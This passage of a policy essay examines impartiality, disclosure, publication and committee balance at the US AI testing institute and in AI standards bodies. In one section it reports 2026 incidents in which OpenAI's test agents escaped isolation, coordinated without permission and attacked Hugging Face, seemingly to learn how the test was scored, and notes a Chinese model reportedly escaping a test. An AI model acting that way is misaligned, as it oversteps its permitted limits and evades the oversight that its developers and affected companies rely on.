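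People who favour work on catastrophe sometimes reply that a larger budget would let the institute work on every kind of harm. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the institute permanently in law would give it $20 million a year, and he told the July hearing that it would eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop. More money would reduce the competition for staff. But the new mandate does not mention discrimination, so even with ten times the budget, the institute could still have nobody working on it. Elected officials could address this more reliably by listing the harms that an institute must cover, because its scientists would then have less freedom to follow their own priorities, whatever those are.

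### Recruitment through one network

Another objection is that people who enter government through the same funder and training programme are likely to share assumptions, and colleagues who share assumptions tend to miss the same mistakes. An institute that hires mainly through one network may therefore make errors that nobody inside it notices, even if each scientist is honest and open-minded.

The best-known evidence for such a network comes from an October 2023 Politico report, summarised in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation with the majority leader each had one of these fellows on their staff. A fourth senator's fellow had come directly from OpenAI.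 Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay people who work in government.

Zwetsloot's organisation, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, ran the fellowship. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off", that Horizon took no policy positions, and that fellows and their host offices decided what to work on. Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence particular policies. He also said that former employees of AI companies can be quite critical of the companies because of what they saw while working for them.

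Later figures make it hard to describe the programme as a service to one party. Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican offices in Congress and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments, which is better evidence of variety than Horizon's own assurances. The article also reports that Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave $2.9 million to start the programme, and that another of the couple's charities gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

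Critics of the fellowship network disagree about its purpose. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the fellowships a conflict of interest because the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Other critics fear that the fellows will exaggerate dangers the industry would rather play down. Both could be partly true, since Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and also paid for much of the research on catastrophic risk. But a critic who wants to show that the fellows distort policy needs to say in which direction.

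None of these reports measured whether the fellows think alike. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology, but a programme can attract like-minded people without screening them. Most of the placements were in Congress. The Washington Examiner lists the Commerce Department among the hosts and describes one fellow who studied AI and biological risks at its export control bureau, but that is far from showing that a single network staffs the testing institute. The objection is sound in principle and gives an institute good reason to recruit widely, but it does not justify rejecting a particular candidate, because one person cannot make a staff uniform.

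### Sparse evidence

The remaining objection is based on Bayes' rule, which implies that a person's conclusion stays close to her prior view when evidence is weak. Evidence on whether AI will cause a catastrophe is weak because no such catastrophe has happened. An official's conclusion will therefore mostly repeat what she believed before she took the job, and the public has no particular reason to defer to those beliefs.

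If one official puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent, their estimates will still be far apart after one weak test result. Someone who read only their conclusions would learn very little about the model, because those conclusions would mostly reflect the officials' starting estimates.

The reasoning is correct, but it applies to both officials. It supports limiting what a testing institute publishes, for example by having staff report what a model did and how strong the evidence is, without adding their own probability of catastrophe. It supports excluding one of the officials only if her prior view is worse grounded than the other's. Sceptics say this is true of the alarmed official, since people have often predicted the end of the world and have so far been wrong. People who are alarmed reply that nobody has built machines like these before, so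 those failed predictions are a poor guide. Choosing between the two priors therefore means settling the original dispute about AI risk, which an appointments panel is badly placed to do.

### Reversing the objections

One test of an objection to an alarmed official is whether it would also exclude an official convinced that the risk is negligible. If it would not, the critic may be objecting to the official's particular view rather than to officials holding prior views.

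The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* shows that Lutnick had a firm view, before any new tests, that earlier safety standards had gone too far. When he renamed the institute in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had long operated "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory", because Lutnick also promised to keep AI secure to national security standards. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the renaming as continuing the institute's core mission. The statement does not mention human extinction or loss of control, so it does not prove that Lutnick thinks those risks negligible.

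As a political head, Lutnick was entitled to say this. But if a career scientist had said it a month before NIST hired her to lead the testing of American models, the argument from trust would apply to her as strongly as to Christiano. A developer that had spent heavily on safety would have reason to wonder whether she would take a bad result seriously. So would a foreign government, particularly since Lutnick, in the same statement, gave the institute the task of ensuring "US dominance of international AI standards".

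The displacement argument also applies to officials who dismiss catastrophe. Such an official will assign few people to test for it, and may or may not use the time saved for work on discrimination. In his statement, Lutnick told the institute to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems, but gave no such instruction about American ones. That choice required a prior judgment about where covert behaviour was likely to occur.

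The objection about networks applies more strongly to officials who are alarmed about catastrophic risk. Dismissive officials may also come from a close professional circle, such as the investors and technologists whom Tani describes as opponents of AI regulation. But researchers on catastrophic risk depend on fewer funders than people who doubt the risk, who work in many companies and university departments. Five alarmed specialists hired by an institute are therefore more likely to all know one another than five sceptics would be. This difference comes from how the field is organised and could change if more funders entered it.

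Officials who fear a catastrophe should accept a test of impartiality even when it goes against them. Anyone who thinks a scientist unfit because she dismissed the risk of extinction in a newspaper article should be ready to disqualify one who predicted extinction. Some would answer that a missed catastrophe does more harm than a false alarm. That is a reason to set a cautious threshold for action, but a sceptical official can apply one that somebody else has set.

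### What the 2026 incidents settled

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools, during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. At a House hearing the day after OpenAI's disclosure, Obernolte called the incident a "loss of control" that showed how urgent the institute's mission was, according to FedScoop.

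Investigators have documented AI agents leaving a test, cooperating without permission and attacking a real company, which a sceptic could reasonably have called speculation before 2026. In 2024 Divyansh Kaushik sympathised with NIST scientists who were apprehensive about testing for "hypothetical risks", but this risk is no longer hypothetical. It also fits Lutnick's instruction to concentrate on demonstrable risks, although the agents were American.

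Obernolte's phrase can mislead, however, because OpenAI lost control of some agents for a few days and then moved to contain them, whereas catastrophic AI risk includes a permanent loss of human control. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Alarmed researchers can take this as confirmation that an AI system may do serious damage while pursuing a trivial goal. Sceptics can answer that the agents had instructions to hack, that people found and stopped them, and that nobody has shown that such systems can survive a determined effort to shut them down. The two groups would again assign different likelihood ratios to the same event.

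An official who predicted this kind of attack deserves credit, but her correct prediction does not confirm an estimate of a 20 percent chance that most people will die, because many people with far lower estimates also expected AI agents to misbehave. An official who called such attacks impossible has more to explain, and a minister could fairly ask him what he would now test differently.

The incident also gives standards writers work they can do without agreeing about the risk of extinction. They can specify how to isolate agents during a test, how to monitor the messages agents send one another, and how quickly a developer whose agents have entered someone else's system must tell the owner. A committee member who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a thousand has nearly as much reason to want those rules as one who puts it at one in five.

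## Disclosure, recusal and published reasons

People who would let scientists with strong opinions write AI standards usually want safeguards in return. Some apply to the official, who may have to declare her shares or stay out of a test. Others apply to the work, such as a rule that an institute must publish its pass mark before anyone runs the test.

Two hypothetical officials at a testing institute illustrate which problems each safeguard catches. One is a scientist who has written that AI will probably kill most people and who has no financial interest in any AI company. The other owns stock in one AI developer and has never said publicly how dangerous she thinks AI is.

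### Declarations and recusal

If an official owns stock in an AI company, a declaration of financial interests reveals it, so her institute can make her sell it or keep her away from the company's models. The declaration does not reveal whether a scientist was already worried about AI risk. Outsiders may also learn little from it. Senior American officials file public forms, but many lower-ranking ones file confidential forms that only their agency and ethics officials see.

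The forms also cover only an official's spouse and dependent children, so they don't list what an adult son or brother owns. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe an inquiry by House Democrats into the unproven allegation that Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions.

A declaration of published positions has the opposite effect. The worried scientist would list her articles and forecasts, and readers of her test reports could watch for signs of alarm. The shareholder's form would be blank, although she may have an equally firm opinion. An institute could reduce this unfairness by asking every official to estimate the risk and say what evidence would change that estimate. An official could still hide her opinion by giving a bland answer, but colleagues would have it on file to compare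 with her later decisions.

Recusal from matters involving a former employer addresses loyalty and resentment. If the worried scientist had come from Anthropic, she would stay away from Anthropic's models for a time, but would bring the same belief to a test of OpenAI's. The rule would not apply to the shareholder if she had never worked for the company whose stock she owns. Her stock would be the reason to withdraw from tests of that company's models, and perhaps of close competitors' models too, since a bad result for a rival could also make her richer. In a small institute, each withdrawal may leave the test to someone less able to run it.

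### Experiments on disclosure

Disclosure is the easiest of these safeguards to adopt, but it can make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, ran an experiment with 147 students. Some, the estimators, briefly saw several jars of coins from about a metre away and earned more for guessing their value accurately. The others, the advisers, could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to the estimators.

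Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was high, and only some of the estimators they advised knew this.

| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, without the estimator's knowledge | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, with the estimator's knowledge | $24.16 | $18.14 |

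Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by another $4.00. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough, and their guesses rose by $1.33. As a result, they earned less and their advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, and that they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

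Later results are mixed. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers found a similar effect using estimates of house prices. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found neither harm nor benefit from disclosure in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that disclosure helped when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, because those who would have to disclose one tended to avoid it.

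Expert readers may not use disclosures much either. *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (2019), by John, Loewenstein and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at a medical journal in which some reviewers saw authors' conflict-of-interest declarations and others did not. Seeing the declarations had no significant effect on how reviewers rated the papers.

Scientists at a testing institute have colleagues who can check their work and reputations they could lose, safeguards that the students in the coin experiment usually lacked. These studies all concerned financial interests, so they do not show what happens when an adviser discloses a belief. But they do suggest that an institute should use the shareholder's declaration to decide whether she works on the test at all, rather than publish it and leave ministers to guess how far to discount her report.

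### Criteria, methods and findings

An institute can also limit what a biased official can do. If it fixes the criteria before anyone sees the results, the worried scientist cannot raise the pass mark after a model does well, and the shareholder cannot lower it after her company's model does badly. This works even if nobody knows about the belief or the stock.

Medical trials give some idea of how much advance disclosure may matter. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large US government-funded heart-disease trials. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, after researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things also changed, including the standard of ordinary treatment, so registration may not explain the whole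 difference.

Someone must also check that researchers keep to their plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) compared the outcomes reported in 67 trials in leading medical journals with those the researchers had said they would measure. For 58 of the trials, the team found discrepancies serious enough to send a correction letter.

Fixed criteria do not help if they are biased. The worried scientist might choose a test that nearly every model fails, and the shareholder might choose one that suits her company's product. Outsiders can notice such bias if the institute publishes its methods along with its findings. It should also publish the doubtful cases and, where safe, enough data for others to repeat the analysis.

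Published reasons are needed even when no one is biased. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not, and the analysts' prior beliefs did not readily explain the differences. In *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (2024), Borjas and Breznau found that beliefs did matter on a more political subject. Teams that favoured immigration tended to estimate that it had better effects on public support for social programmes than teams that opposed it did. A belief can therefore influence an analysis, though it doesn't always, and a reader who sees only the conclusion cannot tell whether it did.

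### Comments, dissent and outside review

An official who must answer public comments in writing has to defend her choices to people who disagree. A developer might object that the worried scientist's loss-of-control test only measures whether a model can follow a long list of instructions. The scientist would then have to explain why the objection is wrong or change the test. The same procedure could expose the shareholder if a company complained that her draft favoured a competitor's design, though the company would be more likely to look for favouritism if it knew she owned stock in that competitor.

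Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, found that business interests sent more than half of the comments on a sample of American rules. Officials who answer every comment equally fully may therefore spend most of their time on industry's objections. They should decide how much space to give an argument by its strength rather than by how many commenters made it.

Recorded dissent helps when a colleague notices a problem but cannot persuade the person in charge. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees file a formal "differing professional opinion" and has a panel review it. If the shareholder dismissed a serious fault in her company's model, a junior tester could file his disagreement. The institute would need to protect him from retaliation and attach his dissent to the report so that readers could see it. Recorded dissent would not help against the worried scientist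 if everyone on her team shared her assumptions, because nobody would dissent.

Outside reviewers can catch a mistake that a whole team has missed, as long as they don't share the team's assumptions or depend on the same funder. Outside advice can come from the EU's scientific panel or from a foreign institute that also runs the test. The foreign test gives the best protection against both officials if the testers do their own analysis before they see the American result.

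### The halt in publication

Most of these checks depend on an institute publishing its work. On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had directed the US institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out an executive order that President Trump had signed a week earlier. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report, which cited unnamed sources.

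The Journal linked the pause to growing fear that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The institute was expected to keep testing models internally and sharing results with other agencies.

The executive order had already given part of the work to more secretive bodies. According to Senator Ted Budd's office in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order directed the Treasury secretary, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, noted that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.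 According to the Journal, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the testing institute was already doing.

The halt was narrower than the Associated Press suggested in November, when it wrote that the institute had stopped publishing its research. On 17 July NIST published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covered a Chinese model. Six days later it published an assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which the institute had carried out with its British counterpart. NIST has since added to its list of releases an item on a third Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and a guide to preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. Officials may have exempted foreign models from the pause, or lifted it for them.

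None of the later assessments was devoted to an American model. The institute had published few of these even before June 2026, and the only ones on NIST's list date from before the 2025 renaming. It therefore had no regular series of reports on American companies, and the pause made one less likely while those companies' models were becoming much more dangerous.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a good example of what the public can learn from a published test. The testers asked the model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The report also gives the test's limits. The simulated network had no active defenders, and one overall score was based on results from only a single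 set of 41 tasks.

Readers can use those details to decide how worried to be. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so while the report could show that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, it could not show how well the American safeguards worked. If an institute publishes mainly on foreign models, the public can get a misleading picture of where the dangers are even if each report is accurate.

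Secrecy may sometimes be justified. A report that describes a new way past a model's safeguards could help an attacker before the developer has fixed the problem, and a company may share an unreleased model only if the testers keep its details private. These are reasons to delay a report or remove parts of it, but they do not explain very well why the government could publish Kimi K3's scores but not an equally general summary for an American model already on sale.

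### Questions from Congress

Members of both parties objected. Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted the NSA's role in protecting national security, but argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

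Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He is the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). His letter, from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), asked for answers by 1 September to four questions:

- What were the specific justifications for removing Collin Burns and Chris Fall, deleting documentation about testing agreements with companies, and blocking the institute's assessment reports?
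- How did the department respond to Kimi K3's weak safeguards and to reports that the model had escaped from a test, and how would it prevent similar incidents?
- How would it measure and reduce the danger from advanced Chinese open-weight models while the institute had no permanent director?
- Would the institute test future Chinese models for propaganda, disinformation and censorship?

Khanna was most concerned about the last of these. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, the institute was supposed to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party positions and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna complained that the institute had stopped publishing such findings. NIST's summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment covers the model's abilities and security but not censorship, which is consistent with his complaint. His question about Fall goes further than the official account,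 which is that Fall resigned.

Outsiders have also struggled to get documents about the new testing framework. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Cairncross's office still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

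If the two imaginary officials' tests are not published, the worried scientist might exaggerate a danger or the shareholder might leave one out, and no independent scientist could correct them. Knowing the worried scientist's beliefs would not help much if nobody could read her findings.

### Reporting to the White House

The institute also moved closer to the president's staff. In a Reuters report carried by CNA on 12 October, a White House official described a plan to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the institute. The White House attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

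In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The two accounts are fairly consistent, but neither shows whether the three officials moved, or whether anyone in the White House can change a report.

Critics fear that the administration will alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. In June the institute lost much of its freedom to publish, which is some evidence of muting. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but an alteration would be harder to detect because the public would need the original findings for comparison.

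Others argue that being near the president could give the institute more influence and perhaps more money. The influence argument is fairly strong, since the institute's tests seem to have made little difference to the June restrictions. Britain's equivalent institute has more influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer.

The argument about money is weaker because Congress decides the budget. Kratsios told a House committee in July that the institute could benefit from more resources, and his support may help. But according to FedScoop, the institute's annual appropriation had stayed at $10 million for three years.

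Influence that depends on one official can also end when he leaves. In November the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* quotes no public explanation, but cites a person familiar with the change as saying that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. The institute's staff could not know whether Davies would want more publication or less.

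### Independence without impartiality

The dispute about the White House concerns political independence, which means that politicians cannot tell an institute what to find or stop it from publishing. This differs from impartiality, which means treating companies alike and weighing the evidence fairly.

An independent body can be partial. When Michael Pertschuk led the Federal Trade Commission, the president could not dismiss him merely because they disagreed about policy, yet Pertschuk had come close to making up his mind about children's advertising before the hearings. A private evaluator may be free of government control but still depend on AI companies for work. The Associated Press notes that companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them.

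A body under political direction can also be impartial. British ministers decide what the AI Security Institute works on, but its scientists can still run the same tests on every company's model and report the results accurately. The worried scientist might test models this way too, even if a minister had told her to work on fraud. Her impartiality would be in danger if the minister also told her which company should pass.

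Publishing the US institute's methods and findings helps with distrust of both its scientists and the White House, since it reveals biased tests as well as political interference with their results. Guaranteeing the institute's independence would not satisfy critics who distrust its scientists' opinions, because a protected director could hire only people who shared his view of catastrophe, and nobody in government could stop him. Appointing scientists without strong views would not satisfy those who distrust the White House, because officials could suppress these scientists' reports just as easily.

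### What the bills and laws require

The main federal proposal on the institute is H.R. 9363, which would write it into law for five years. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) records that a House committee advanced the bill on 25 June, a week after its introduction. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, contains several provisions that bear on these safeguards:

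- The director "may" publish any evaluation or assessment that he considers appropriate, but doesn't have to.
- Any publication should go through NIST's internal review as far as the director thinks practicable.
- The institute may not publish information that a company provides without the company's consent, and governments may not use it to regulate the company's related activity.
- The director may send assessments and recommendations directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office.

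Transformer argues that putting the institute into law would help insulate it from politics. That would make the institute harder to abolish during those five years, but the text does little to protect its findings. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no special protection from dismissal. A secretary who disliked a report could replace a director who wanted to publish it. The consent rule could also hinder publication if a company claimed that the institute's test results contained information it had provided.

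Direct access to the White House is a better idea because it would give the director some of the influence that supporters of the new reporting line want, without making him report to the president's staff. The bill could also require him to send the same assessment to Congress, so that officials could not quietly suppress it. As written, it requires the secretary to send Congress an annual report on matters such as the institute's budget, priorities and staffing, but not its individual test results.

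The substitute has no conflict-of-interest rule of its own, but the institute's staff would be federal employees, so the ordinary ethics laws would apply to them. The substitute also doesn't mention beliefs about AI risk. The director would only need suitable experience and qualifications, so both the worried scientist and someone who dismissed catastrophe could qualify. The secretary would have to recommend ways to recruit people, including fellowships and temporary assignments from outside government, which makes the ethics laws more important.

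State proposals focus on the private organisations that check AI companies. An early version of California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Before approving a body, the attorney general would have considered its staff's qualifications and the body's independence from the AI industry, and could have withdrawn approval from any that lost that independence. Approved bodies would also have reported the combined results of their assessments each year.

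That test of independence would probably exclude an organisation that an AI developer controlled, but it would not exclude one whose staff all expected catastrophe, or all dismissed it, as long as their money came from elsewhere. California's AB 1405 instead relies on a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. A register makes it easier to find out who the auditors are, but someone still has to notice misconduct and report it.

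Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit requirement. This can provide outside review that a developer might otherwise avoid, but much depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a study of industrial pollution in Gujarat, India. Factories normally hired their own auditors, but for a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit.

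The same question arises about federal plans. Cybersecurity Dive describes a draft of the Great American AI Act that would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to retain a licensed auditor. In a voluntary accord signed with Trump in September, six technology companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). An independent committee was to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether the companies were keeping to the accord.

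In both arrangements, the companies would hire the auditors they depend on for a favourable report. Licensing would help to remove incompetent or corrupt auditors, and the independent committee might do the same. The Gujarat study suggests that having someone other than the developer assign and pay the auditor would be a stronger protection. That would reduce the auditor's financial reason to please the company, but it would not change any opinion the auditor held about catastrophic risk.

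## Balanced membership of committees and standards bodies

Changing who pays an auditor does not remove the auditor's opinions, so a government could instead give the work to a committee whose members disagree. A balance rule sets the committee's membership so that no single interest or point of view dominates. One member may openly argue for developers and another for consumers, as long as neither can get a text adopted over the objections of the rest. This is less demanding for each member than an impartiality rule, because the others expect a developer's engineer to argue for the developer.

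Most balance rules concern interests, such as those of the companies that make a product and the people who use it, and fewer concern beliefs. An AI committee can be well balanced in interests but badly unbalanced in beliefs, or the reverse.

### Impartial procedures

In 2000 a committee of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed on six principles for writing international standards. The principles matter because WTO members must generally base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

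- Transparency: a standards body tells people what it is working on and lets them comment on drafts.
- Openness: the relevant bodies of every WTO member can take part.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process favours nobody in particular and tries to reconcile conflicting arguments.
- Effectiveness and relevance: standards meet real needs and do not distort trade.
- Coherence: standards bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting one another's work.
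- Development dimension: developing countries get help to take part.

"Impartiality" here is a requirement on the committee's procedure, not on what its experts believe. The process must not "give privilege to, or favour the interests of" particular suppliers, countries or regions, including in who can attend, how the committee treats comments and what it charges for documents. This is close to the even-handedness between parties that Justice Scalia described. A committee whose members all expected an AI catastrophe could meet this requirement by admitting every country and considering every comment fairly.

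Weiss (2016) concludes from the WTO decision that whether a standard is international depends on how a body develops it, not on the body's name. His article appeared on the website of ASTM, an American organisation that had an interest in this reading because its standards compete with ISO's.

The White House Office of Management and Budget applies similar principles to American agencies. Its 2016 *Revised Circular A-119* tells agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. A body that writes such standards needs openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus, which means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. Balance means that many kinds of parties have a real part in the work and none controls the decisions.

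OMB proposed replacing the older phrase "balance of interest" with "balance of representation". Commenters questioned the change, and some argued that the main aim was to prevent one interest from dominating. OMB settled on "balance" alone to leave standards bodies some flexibility in how they achieve it.

The circular also tells agencies that mainly empirical standards for measurement or testing ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards that depend on less objective factors. A method for counting how many attacks a model's safeguards block would therefore need less scrutiny than a rule on how many they must block.

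The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the private organisations that write American National Standards. Under the balance criteria in its *Essential Requirements* (ANSI, 2025), no interest category should have more than a third of the members on a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority on any other committee. An organisation has to consider at least three categories (producers, users and general interest) and may add others, such as labour, insurers or testing laboratories.

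These numbers are less strict than caps, though people often use that word for them. ANSI calls them the "historical" criteria, and a committee that doesn't meet them must try to recruit from the missing categories unless ANSI has approved another formula. Nobody has to test for dominance unless an affected party complains in writing.

Under ANSI's definition, a group can dominate a committee through superior leverage or influence, as well as through its number of seats, if this keeps other views from getting a fair hearing. An AI developer with two seats out of twelve might dominate a committee if it had written the only draft and owned the only computers able to run the proposed test.

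### A committee of twelve

Suppose an organisation accredited by ANSI sets up a committee of twelve to write a safety standard on whether AI agents can escape human control. Three members work for developers, three for businesses that use agents, and three for testing laboratories. The other three come from universities and count as general interest. Each category has a quarter of the seats, so the committee meets ANSI's criterion for balance.

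One voting rule that ANSI gives as an example requires at least two-thirds of the votes cast to be in favour. If all twelve members vote, a standard needs eight votes to pass, so the three developers need five allies to pass one and two to block one.

Suppose all twelve committee members put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent. They may argue for months about who should pay for a test, but they are unlikely to ask whether the danger justifies it. If all twelve put the chance at 0.1 percent, they may leave the test out with just as little discussion of whether it is justified. ANSI's criterion allows both committees, because it classifies members by the business or other interests of their employers and sponsors.

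A committee whose members disagree widely about risk can still lack balance. Twelve employees of AI developers might estimate the risk at anywhere from 0.1 to 50 percent, but their committee would fail ANSI's criterion, and rightly, because all twelve employers could gain from a standard too expensive for smaller competitors to meet.

Balancing interests does help a little to balance beliefs. A business that has to pay for an expensive test has a reason to question the forecast behind it, whatever its representative thinks. But the representative may not know enough to question the forecast well, and she may not try if she agrees with it.

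An organiser could seek balance by asking candidates how high they think the risk is and recruiting people who disagree. Some candidates would then adjust their answers to get a seat. A single number would also be a crude way to sort them, because the risk covers several outcomes. Paul Christiano, for example, gave separate estimates for AI takeover, mass death and a ruined future. A better method is to ask what each candidate thinks the standard should contain and why, and then look for serious arguments that nobody on the list would make.

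### "Fairly balanced" in American law

The U.S. Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires balance in beliefs, at least on its face. It governs groups of outsiders who advise the president or federal agencies. Each group's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions the committee will perform. A separate clause requires safeguards so that neither the appointing official nor a special interest inappropriately influences the advice. Meetings and records must generally be open.

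Courts disagree about whether they can enforce the balance clause. In *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade* (2008), public health groups sued over the membership of trade advisory committees. The Ninth Circuit dismissed their case because it found no meaningful standard for deciding when a committee was fairly balanced.

In the best-known recent case, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued an order in 2017 barring anyone who held an EPA research grant from the agency's 22 advisory committees. Scientists and non-profit groups sued. In *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the EPA because it had not explained why it was abandoning its earlier conclusion that grant holders could give objective advice on matters unrelated to their grants. The court held that it could review the order because federal regulations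 on advisory committees gave it a standard to apply. According to Justia's summary, it rejected the argument that the order was unlawful just because it differed from the government's uniform ethics rules.

This case concerned inappropriate influence and an unexplained change of policy, though people sometimes cite it as proof that courts enforce balance. In a parallel case that dealt with balance more directly, the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the order mostly excluded academics and people from non-profits, and so tilted the committees towards regulated industries. ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* (2020) reports that a lower court dismissed this claim for lack of an objective standard, but the First Circuit revived it.

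A federal court in New York cancelled the EPA's order in April 2020. The court did not make the agency reopen the membership of any committee, according to LexBlog's *Three Strikes and the EPA's Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out* (2020). The ruling therefore did not guarantee that scientists kept out by the order would get their seats back.

A later case is much closer to the committee of twelve. In 2021 a new EPA administrator dismissed the members of the agency's seven-seat Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee and chose replacements from 115 nominees. Two scientists with industry experience, Stanley Young and Louis Anthony Cox, sued after failing to get seats. They complained that the committee had no industry representative and that its members all agreed with the administrator about limits on fine particles in the air.

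In *Young v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against the scientists. He held that courts could review a committee's balance, which he called a close question, but that officials had wide discretion over how to achieve it. A range of expertise was enough for a scientific committee, and this one's members worked in fields including toxicology, respiratory medicine, ecology and biostatistics. Kelly accepted that the scientists "may be right" that the new members all held similar views on the need for stricter limits, but he didn't think this broke the law.

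Kelly distinguished the case from *NAACP Legal Defense Fund v. Barr* (2020), in which a commission on policing consisted entirely of law enforcement officials. The court in that case found a violation and later required the commission's report to carry a notice about it. But that commission gave policy advice, and the government had not argued that its membership was balanced.

The result in *Young* is reasonable for air pollution. Toxicologists and physicians who agree about fine particles may agree because they have seen the same large body of evidence, and judges are poorly qualified to decide which dissenters deserve a seat. But the reasoning gives the words "points of view" very little effect on technical committees. It also suits AI risk less well, because evidence about a catastrophe is sparse, and a computer scientist, an economist and a biologist could all have taken their estimates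 from the same few essays.

### The president's science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is a current test of these rules. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force agreed at its first meeting to commission a report from the council on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

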